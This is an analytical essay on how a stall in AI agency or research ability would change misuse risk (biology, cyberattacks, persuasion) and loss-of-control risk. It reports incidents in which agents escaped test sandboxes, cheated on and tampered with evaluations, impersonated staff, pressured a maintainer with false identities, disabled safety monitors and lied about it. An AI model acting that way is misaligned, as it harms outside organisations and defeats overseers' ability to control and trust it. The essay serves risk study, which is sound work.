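Morris and colleagues argue that catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack or exploiting a computer system, usually require a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge rather than one narrow skill. They therefore treat a rise in an AI's general floor, the baseline of ability above which its particular strengths stand out, as a warning in itself. A higher and smoother floor may mean that the AI is becoming able to carry out complex plans. They also expect specialised dangerous abilities to develop more easily from a higher floor, but they don't test this.

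The product model supports part of their argument. Raising the later AI's sustained execution from 0.1 to 0.2 would double its chance of completing the route. Raising its knowledge by the same amount, from 0.9 to 1, would increase that chance by only a ninth.

An uneven stall makes the warning harder to interpret because Morris and colleagues don't give a formula for the floor. If the floor is the level of the weakest ability, the AI's floor in the example stays at 0.1, but if it is the average, it rises from 0.4 to 0.7. An evaluator who watched only the weakest ability would see no change while the assisted amateur's chance of success rose from 10% to 58%.

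For misuse, the combined floor of the person and the AI is more informative than the AI's own. In the example, their weakest step improves from 0.5 to 0.8 with the later AI, which does give a warning. The AI's own weakest ability is a better guide to what it could do without help, provided the route requires that ability.

Morris and colleagues accept that tracking the floor isn't enough, because a sudden improvement in one ability could take people by surprise. They give the example of an unexpected jump in finding software vulnerabilities, which could endanger power grids or banks before defences caught up. An attacker who already had the other abilities needed could exploit that jump even if the AI's general floor hardly moved.

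## Misuse when knowledge, coding and persuasion outrun autonomy

If AI's ability to carry out long tasks on its own stalled, a human attacker could still keep the project going and do the physical work. On this argument, such a stall would reduce the risk of misuse less than any other catastrophic risk.

Attackers with enough persistence already exist. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The article also reports a University of Cambridge study that found Boko Haram militants had used several commercial chatbots for combat operations, weapons engineering and propaganda. By contrast, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological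 weapons project by itself, or made or released a pathogen without supervision.

The argument depends on people being competent at the tasks the AI leaves to them and able to use its advice well. How true this is varies among biology, computer intrusion and persuasion.

### Biology: a trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested both assumptions on 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. Everyone first had four hours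 of training in using language models. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.6.

The AI group did somewhat better on partial measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success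 or more than doubled it.

The trial was too small to show whether AI helped, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is weak evidence that AI gave no help, but fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn novices into competent virologists.

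Lack of persistence doesn't explain the failures. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 four-hour sessions. Although they were paid to attend, they supplied the sustained effort that a human user would contribute in the argument about misuse, and most of them still failed. They lacked either practical skill or good advice.

### Whether hands-on skill is the main barrier

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) attributes more of the failure to bad advice. The paper, by researchers from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, reanalyses a task that begins with choices participants can make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 AI-assisted participants who got this far, the original trial recorded 56 as having chosen correctly. The participants' laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use an approach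 that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original records implied.

If better advice had led all 60 to choose correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. This part of the barrier would keep shrinking during an agency stall, because it depends on the AI's knowledge.

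Other computer-based tests also suggest the advice has improved. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that may be relevant to real-world risks.

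However, such scores are a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025, before the trial began, according to a post by one of the trial's co-authors published by METR (2026). Novices may also fail to use a model's full abilities. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that on a widely used virology test, leading experts scored 22%, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices may have used weaker models, but the gap is still evidence against the product model's simple rule for combining a person with an AI.

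Biologists and biosecurity researchers disagree about how much the difficulty of lab work still protects against misuse. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that published protocols have existed for decades, so finding instructions was never the hard part. Scientists learn to carry out the protocols by failing repeatedly under an experienced mentor. Even measuring out small amounts of liquid can take a student more than 50 attempts.

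Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that tacit knowledge covers skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, even without supervision, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think some dangerous outcomes require only the basic skills.

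The main question is which skills a dangerous project requires. In the trial, more than half of the participants without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult for beginners. This supports Jia and colleagues' view of how fast people can learn. But only about 6% of all participants completed the core tasks, which supports Olvera's view of how hard the whole process is. Either way, hands-on skill is a barrier that a determined person can reduce with practice, which an agency stall in AI would not slow, and a trained biologist has already passed much of it.

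### Known weapons and novel weapons

A stall in research judgment would affect some biological and chemical risks more than others. Two Anthropic thresholds help to separate them. CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making existing weapons, and CB-2 covers abilities relevant to making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts.

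Someone trying to reproduce a known weapon knows that it can work, so a stall in AI's research ability would offer little protection against this danger, which Anthropic already guards against. Developing a novel weapon means choosing among many possible designs when experiments are slow and their results are hard to interpret. If AI stopped improving at such choices, it might never replace the experts that a group without scientists would need.

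But an expert can supply the missing judgment. Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* describes a case from Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse, in which the company blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military research institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* says the biological cases in the report came from scientists who had hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether that purpose was weapons or legitimate medicine, so it blocked the activity. The company considered its older models too weak to give a skilled user much help with dangerous research, but its newer models can handle far more complex scientific work.

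Specialised tools can also provide some of the novelty. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models of genomes to help design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. A general-purpose language model with poor research judgment might still help a scientist use such tools. A research stall would therefore protect best against people who lack scientific expertise and can't recruit anyone who has it.

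Anthropic's thresholds aren't designed to detect a stall. A model could improve greatly and still fall short of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic also updated that threshold in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, so assessments from before and after the update may not be comparable.

### Cyberattacks: where an agency stall matters most

An agency stall would probably limit misuse most in cyberattacks, because breaking into a large network can take dozens of dependent steps, all done on computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on this kind of attack with "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulation that ends with stealing data from a corporate network.

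No model had completed the attack before Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, it took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed another simulated attack, on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that one before.

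Mythos Preview's advantage was mainly in long sequences of steps. On AISI's "Apprentice" level challenges, which are isolated tasks, UC Today reports that it completed more than 85%, but that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well. The Decoder reports that newer models complete more of the long attack than their predecessors with the same computing power, so greater use of computing power doesn't explain all of the progress.

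If all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a 30% chance of completing the attack would imply a 96.3% chance of success at each step, and a 60% chance would imply 98.4%. Each test had ten attempts, so the difference between 30% and 60% could be due to chance. If per-step reliability stalled at 98.4%, an agent would complete a 64-step attack only 36% of the time and a 128-step attack 13% of the time.

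A human partner could raise these figures. If a person caught and corrected half of the agent's mistakes, its chance of completing the 32-step attack would rise from 60% to about 78%. Skilled criminals also carry out long intrusions themselves, so for them an agency stall would mainly limit how many attacks they could run at once. They would soon run out of people if they had to supervise every operation, but reliable agents would let them add operations for little more than the cost of computing.

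AI could keep getting better at finding software flaws throughout the stall, because the results can often be verified. Attackers who already know how to exploit a flaw would benefit from each improvement, even if the AI could never carry out the rest of the attack. This could make established criminal groups and states more dangerous while helping novices less.

AISI's results overstate what an agent could do to a well-defended company, because the simulated networks had no active defenders or security monitoring. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* concludes that Mythos Preview couldn't reliably attack hardened networks on its own. AISI is building harder tests with active defences. Even if AI abilities stalled now, agents could still take over a weakly defended network without help.

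### Persuasion: harm that needs little autonomy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on a British political issue, discussed it with either an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

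The human persuaders had strong reasons to do well, since most groups competed for a top prize of £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (percentage points) | AI's lead over them (percentage points) |
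|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't produce a statistically significant improvement.

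The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so a dishonest user would lose little persuasiveness by having the AI make things up.

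None of this required much long-horizon agency. The AI followed a strategy the researchers had written, and the median political conversation had only six exchanges. A stall in agency would barely affect such conversations, and progress in persuasion could make them more effective.

Lasting influence is harder to achieve. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Repeated conversations might maintain the change, but the researchers didn't test this. An attacker could try this without an autonomous agent, since ordinary software can start a new conversation every week and give the model notes from the previous ones.

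Changing someone's opinion on a policy, or persuading them to give away part of a £1 bonus, is also far from causing a catastrophe. For misuse, persuasion matters mostly as one step in a larger plan, such as deceiving an employee to get into a company's network or recruiting someone with a missing skill. These experiments provide little evidence of how well AI would do that, because the participants were paid volunteers who were talking to strangers and risked little by agreeing. The effects of mass persuasion on society raise different questions, which belong under structural risk.

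A covert influence campaign does require planning over a longer period. Anthropic's September system card describes a test of how well models could plan and run a simulated campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. A stall in autonomy could limit campaigns that AI runs alone, but political organisations and intelligence services already have people who can do the planning.

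### Barriers that AI does not remove

Even with AI's help, real attackers have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. The laboratory trial didn't test this, because it supplied both to its participants. Governments can make such materials harder to obtain. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA to deter bioterrorism, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

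Attackers also need a motive. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim says that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and the article adds that the few who do rarely have the expertise and resources for a biological attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that AI will give people with the motive the ability they lack. The rarity of the motive limits the danger, but AI could still multiply it. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people wanted to carry out such an attack and 10 of them had the skill. If AI gave the skill to another 40, the number of capable attackers would rise from 10 to 50.

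Such barriers are good reasons to expect fewer attacks than we would from AI test scores alone, but a stall in AI agency wouldn't strengthen them.

### Attackers and defenders

The abilities that help attackers also help defenders. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told The Irish Times that information useful for making a biological weapon is also useful for making an antidote or vaccine. The United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. In cybersecurity, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a testing alliance with rival AI developers and other companies.

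An uneven stall could still favour intruders over defenders. Better flaw-finding helps a software company as much as an intruder at first, and the company may have earlier access to the best models. But defenders then have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an intruder needs only one machine that still has the flaw. Reliable agents could do much of that long, repetitive work. If agency stalled while flaw-finding improved, organisations with small technical staffs might fall behind on fixes even though AI had found the flaws.

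A research stall could have a similarly mixed effect in biology. It would make novel weapons harder to develop, but it would also slow vaccine and treatment research that depends on choosing promising directions. Attackers would still have access to knowledge of existing weapons.

Defenders look weaker in persuasion. Expert debaters couldn't match AI even with coaching, and participants were poor at noticing false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Limiting how attackers reach people, for example by checking account holders' identities, may work better than trying to out-argue every message.

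### How existing abilities spread during a stall

Misuse could increase even if the best models stopped improving, because more people would gain access to existing abilities. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of a given AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, an attack that requires $1,000 of computing today would require about $16 worth in three years, so someone who can afford one attempt now could then afford more than 60.

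Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so developers can't easily reverse the spread of its abilities. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can monitor accounts, block suspicious requests and vet people who want access to advanced abilities. Those controls don't apply to a copy running on someone else's computer, and that person can also try to remove the model's built-in safeguards.

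One company's refusal to answer a question may do little to restrict access to the information. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher put a legitimate question about a method used in clinical diagnosis to two Claude models and four leading open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but all the others answered, so the refusal didn't keep the information out of reach. An expert colleague scored the best open-weight answers, from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 85% each and Claude Opus 5's at 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents and Opus 5's cost $2.15. One question and one grader can't establish which model knows the most biology.

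Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to Mint, Anthropic's September misuse report described a covert, industrial-scale distillation campaign.

Cheaper and open models may stay behind the leading models while those keep improving, but they could catch up in any ability where the leading models stall. If long-horizon agency stopped improving at today's level, the ability to take over a weakly defended network could still spread from a few closely monitored models to many that nobody monitors. People would also get better at using the models they had. Hong and colleagues expect novices' ability to get useful help from AI to change as they become more familiar with it, which could increase uplift even if the AI didn't improve.

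If all abilities stalled, defenders would also gain time, and a fixed set of abilities is easier to prepare for than a growing one. A software company could use today's models to find and fix the flaws that cheaper models will be able to find in two years. An uneven stall would help defenders less, because flaw-finding, biological knowledge and persuasion would keep improving while the older abilities spread.

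## Loss of control when agency or research stalls

A stall in long-horizon agency should reduce the risk of losing control of AI more than the risk of misuse, because a misaligned system has no human attacker to keep its project going. The size of the difference depends on what a system would need in order to take power from people and keep it.

### What the argument for concern requires

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems with three properties. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It is capable of agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if that model is good enough to predict the effects of gaining more computing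 power, for example, or of stopping people from turning it off.

Power helps with almost any objective, so a system with all three properties might seek it even if no one intended it to. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps, and the probability of each assumes the earlier ones have happened. In 2021 he put the chance of all six happening by 2070 at about 5%, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. The effects of the two stalls in this table are inferred from his argument and are not his estimates.

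| Carlsmith's step | If agency stalls | If research judgment stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with all three properties become feasible | Less likely | Slightly less likely |
| People have strong incentives to build them | Little change | Little change |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | Little change | Perhaps more likely, with less AI help on safety |
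| Some systems seek power and do great damage | Less likely | Little change |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Much less likely | Less likely |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | No change | No change |

During an agency stall, systems would still be capable of agentic planning in Carlsmith's sense. He counts any system that plans even a single action, including the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The stall would limit how far a system could get with a plan before an error ruined it. Strategic awareness would probably keep improving, because it depends mostly on knowledge and reasoning. A research stall would change the first step even less, because Carlsmith requires outstanding performance at only some of the tasks that bring power.

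An agency stall that halved the chance of the fifth step and changed nothing else would halve the overall risk. To remove nearly all of the risk, the stall would have to make at least one step almost impossible.

### Why a stall might keep people in control

Morris and colleagues suggest that a very uneven system may be harder to lose control of because it depends on people. They also expect this dependence to lead to more human oversight.

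*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains why the risk should rise steeply with ability. More capable systems are more likely to deceive their developers strategically, partly because they can do more reasoning that nobody can read. People also give them more work and access, and check them less. A more capable system also has a better chance of success if it tries to take power. Even after escaping its developer's control, it would have to outcompete humanity.

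Redwood Research roughly estimates the risk from AI at a company that makes no special effort to deal with hidden misalignment. AI systems that tripled the speed of AI research and development would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance is about 5% for systems that made this work ten times as fast, and 25% for systems only just able to do all of it. These guesses are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, a stall that kept AI from fully automating research would avoid much of the danger.

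The same account gives two reasons for caution. Redwood Research expects reinforcement learning on long tasks to make misalignment more likely, and developers might use more of it to overcome a stall in agency. This training could worsen their systems' aims before it improved the systems' agency. Redwood Research also expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high. During a stall, companies might use misaligned systems for years without finding out, because the systems couldn't yet do much to pursue their aims. If the stall then ended suddenly, those systems' successors might already have extensive access.

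An AI that is poor at long-term planning should also reveal its misbehavior, which is a further reason for reassurance. Hiding a project for weeks is itself a long task, and small chances of detection would add up. Carlsmith similarly expects misaligned systems to make fewer revealing mistakes as they get better at anticipating consequences. People could study a weak planner's failures while the stakes were still low.

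This argument depends on which part of planning has stalled. A system might be good at predicting what would get it caught but bad at carrying out a long scheme. It might then do nothing suspicious, and people could mistake its good behaviour for good aims. We should expect the clearest warnings from systems that misjudge what people will notice.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. The model mainly responsible was an internal one comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

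Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned in a total of six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, each in its own closed test environment, had used a message board that nobody had authorised. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the findings that the agents found a way to cheat on the entire test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheated answers, and also tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 agents took part in the attack. The investigation covered only 7 to 13 July, a period that OpenAI chose.

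The attack required strong hacking and coding skills, and enough understanding of the test to look for ways around it. It also required days of sustained work, but the agents could share it. An agent that lost track of the project could read what others had posted, and the project could continue if any one agent failed.

### How AI systems could make up for weak agency

The Hugging Face incident suggests that many copies working in parallel can partly make up for each copy's lack of persistence. Carlsmith allows for this, since what he calls a system can be made up of many smaller systems that interact.

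A harmless experiment gives some idea of how this works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had groups of five AI agents look for ways to make other models safer, for up to 48 hours at a time. Each agent started a new session for every attempt and relied on its notes from earlier ones. A group that also posted its results on a shared forum closed 23.3% of the gap between a model's original safety scores and perfect scores, compared with 17.1% for a group without the forum. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the difference is suggestive.

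Copies of an AI are a poorer substitute for a stalled ability when the parts of a project can't be checked separately. A thousand agents can search for a flaw in a program because each can check whether it has found one. They may do no better than one agent at noticing that a whole strategy is failing, particularly if they share a weakness. A large group of agents also leaves more evidence for people to find.

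A system could also persuade or pay people to do what it cannot. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access, with some safeguards turned off. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* reports that agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm from any of the runs. The conditions were too unusual to give a failure rate for ordinary AI products.

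The maintainer's refusal shows that an agent's dependence on people can be a protection. But an agent can approach many people and may need only one to agree. If its persuasive skill kept improving during an agency stall, its arguments would also get better. An agent with access to money might not need to persuade anyone to support its aims, since it could pay people for small jobs that looked innocent.

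The stall could also make people less careful. A company that believed its agents could not carry out a long scheme might let them handle its email, payments and code with little supervision. A misaligned agent could then do serious harm in a few steps. Carlsmith expects people to find it increasingly hard to resist deploying useful systems, especially under competition, even if they suspect the systems might sometimes seek power.

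People don't always act on warnings either. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach emerged more than two months earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Other organisations may notice even less. In October, India's cybersecurity agency disclosed that AI agents under test had entered Indian organisations' live systems and read confidential records. None of the organisations noticed the intrusions until the AI companies told them, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026).

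So a stall in agency would make warnings more likely, but it wouldn't ensure that anyone noticed them or responded.

### From a serious incident to lasting loss of control

The Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true* quotes Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, as saying "significant loss of control events" are already happening. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Russell has a good case by that definition, because AI agents had access to Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

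But OpenAI regained control, and within weeks it published an analysis of what had gone wrong. Carlsmith's fifth step requires people to lose power permanently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes between catastrophes that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow eventual recovery, and existential disasters from which humanity never fully recovers. The July incident was far less severe than either.

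Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each stage leading to such a disaster needs its own evidence. A system first has to do something dangerous. The harm then has to spread, attempts to stop it have to fail, and people have to be unable to recover. The 2026 incidents are strong evidence that agents can act outside the limits people set. They provide much less evidence about whether agents could survive a determined effort to remove them, or obtain money and computing power for months while people searched for them.

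An agency stall would offer the most protection in those later stages. To resist people for months, an AI would have to adapt to their countermeasures and recover from setbacks, and people could learn from each failed attempt. A stall at today's level would not prevent another incident like the one in July, because agents already have the abilities it required.

One of the investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and suggested it might be the last. It is more likely to be the last if agency keeps improving, because later systems may get better at concealing what they do. If agency stalled, we should expect more such warnings and some real damage.

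### Misaligned aims or missing context

An AI system can act dangerously even when its aims aren't misaligned. Morris and colleagues use the term "Golem Problem" for a system that has extraordinary ability in a narrow field but too little common sense to operate safely. In Jewish folklore, a golem is a clay figure that obeys orders, sometimes so literally that it causes disaster. Similarly, an AI that is excellent at programming might damage a hospital's computers because it doesn't recognise what they are for.

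An experiment in October may be an example. According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), the research company Trajectory Labs asked agents for official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, which runs the relevant benchmark, for confidential information. Some also pretended to be Epoch AI staff. When the researchers gave the agents a copy of the site, some realised it was a copy and reconnected to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

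A sensible person would probably have concluded that the answers didn't exist. The agents could get around obstacles but didn't treat them as a reason to stop. That fits the Golem Problem, although impersonating staff also suggests that the agents were willing to deceive.

The Hugging Face incident is similarly hard to classify. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously. OpenAI has described the agents as trying to solve the evaluation and has also called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Both descriptions could be true, because an agent can pursue the task it was given and still have learned that cheating and hiding evidence are acceptable ways to complete it.

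Concealment is better evidence of misalignment than damage, because a system that hides its actions has probably represented them as something people would object to, but it isn't conclusive. tv3.lt's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* describes two cases at OpenAI in October. An agent told not to send workplace messages took this as permission to turn off alerts to the safety team. Three days later, while copying some code, another agent removed the program that was monitoring it, then told a programmer it hadn't. OpenAI couldn't yet say whether its models were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid oversight.

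An agent that causes damage through ignorance should improve if developers give it more context, but a misaligned agent could use that context to avoid detection. Restricting an agent's access helps in both cases, so it is a sensible first response when nobody knows the cause.

An uneven stall could make golems more dangerous. They would get better at coding and hacking, and people would give them more to do, but they might still fail to see how their actions fit into a larger situation, which could lead to a severe accident. They are less likely to cause lasting loss of control, because a system that isn't seeking power has no particular reason to resist when people try to stop it.

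### A research stall and self-improving AI

If AI systems could do all the work of improving AI, their successors might become far more capable before people could understand or control them. A stall in AI systems' research judgment would slow this process, because people would still have to choose many of the research directions.

Suppose people still choose the directions of AI research, which is a fifth of the work, and AI does everything else almost instantly. Research could then go at most five times as fast, because the remaining fifth would still take as long as before. It could go ten times as fast only if people's part were no more than a tenth of the original work. A research stall might therefore allow Redwood Research's threefold speed-up but prevent its tenfold one. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which is below both figures.

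This limit could be weaker than it looks, because fast experiments reduce the need for good judgment. A team that can run a thousand experiments instead of two can try even its less promising ideas, so it doesn't have to choose as carefully. Morris and colleagues also point out that AI might get more research out of the same hardware by scheduling experiments and using the chips more efficiently. The gain would depend on whether AI's strengths matched whatever was holding researchers back.

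A research stall also wouldn't remove Carlsmith's concern, because his argument would still apply if people built dangerous systems at an ordinary pace. He puts less emphasis than some writers on AI rapidly improving itself. The main benefit of a research stall is more time to make AI safer.

### Whether AI could still help with alignment

The same stall could deprive people of AI's help in using that time. Chen and colleagues provide evidence of how much AI can already help. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and complying with harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. For each failure, a group of five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods. Each method was used to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and then scored.

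For each safety benchmark, the score measured how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across three to five benchmarks. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by fixing only one symptom. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

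For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the unwanted behaviour in nearly all of the simulated conversations Chen and colleagues used as an additional check.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents had an advantage because they learned from about 150 scored methods, while the researchers couldn't revise theirs. But 30 runs that began with a researcher's idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

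The agents mostly relied on published approaches, so their results don't show that they had good research judgment. For example, 98% of their methods for stopping a model from agreeing with users' false beliefs trained the model on its own better answers, much as earlier researchers had done. People had already chosen which failures to fix and which benchmarks to use, and the agents could soon see which methods worked. Alignment work of this kind could probably continue during a research stall.

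Models might even be able to help align models stronger than themselves. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the early version's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same test that produced these scores, so the true gap could be larger.

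The experiment also shows why somebody has to check the agents' work. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their proposals. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating.

Much of alignment research has no such score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely test whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, judge what the results imply, and combine many results into an overall estimate of whether a system is safe.

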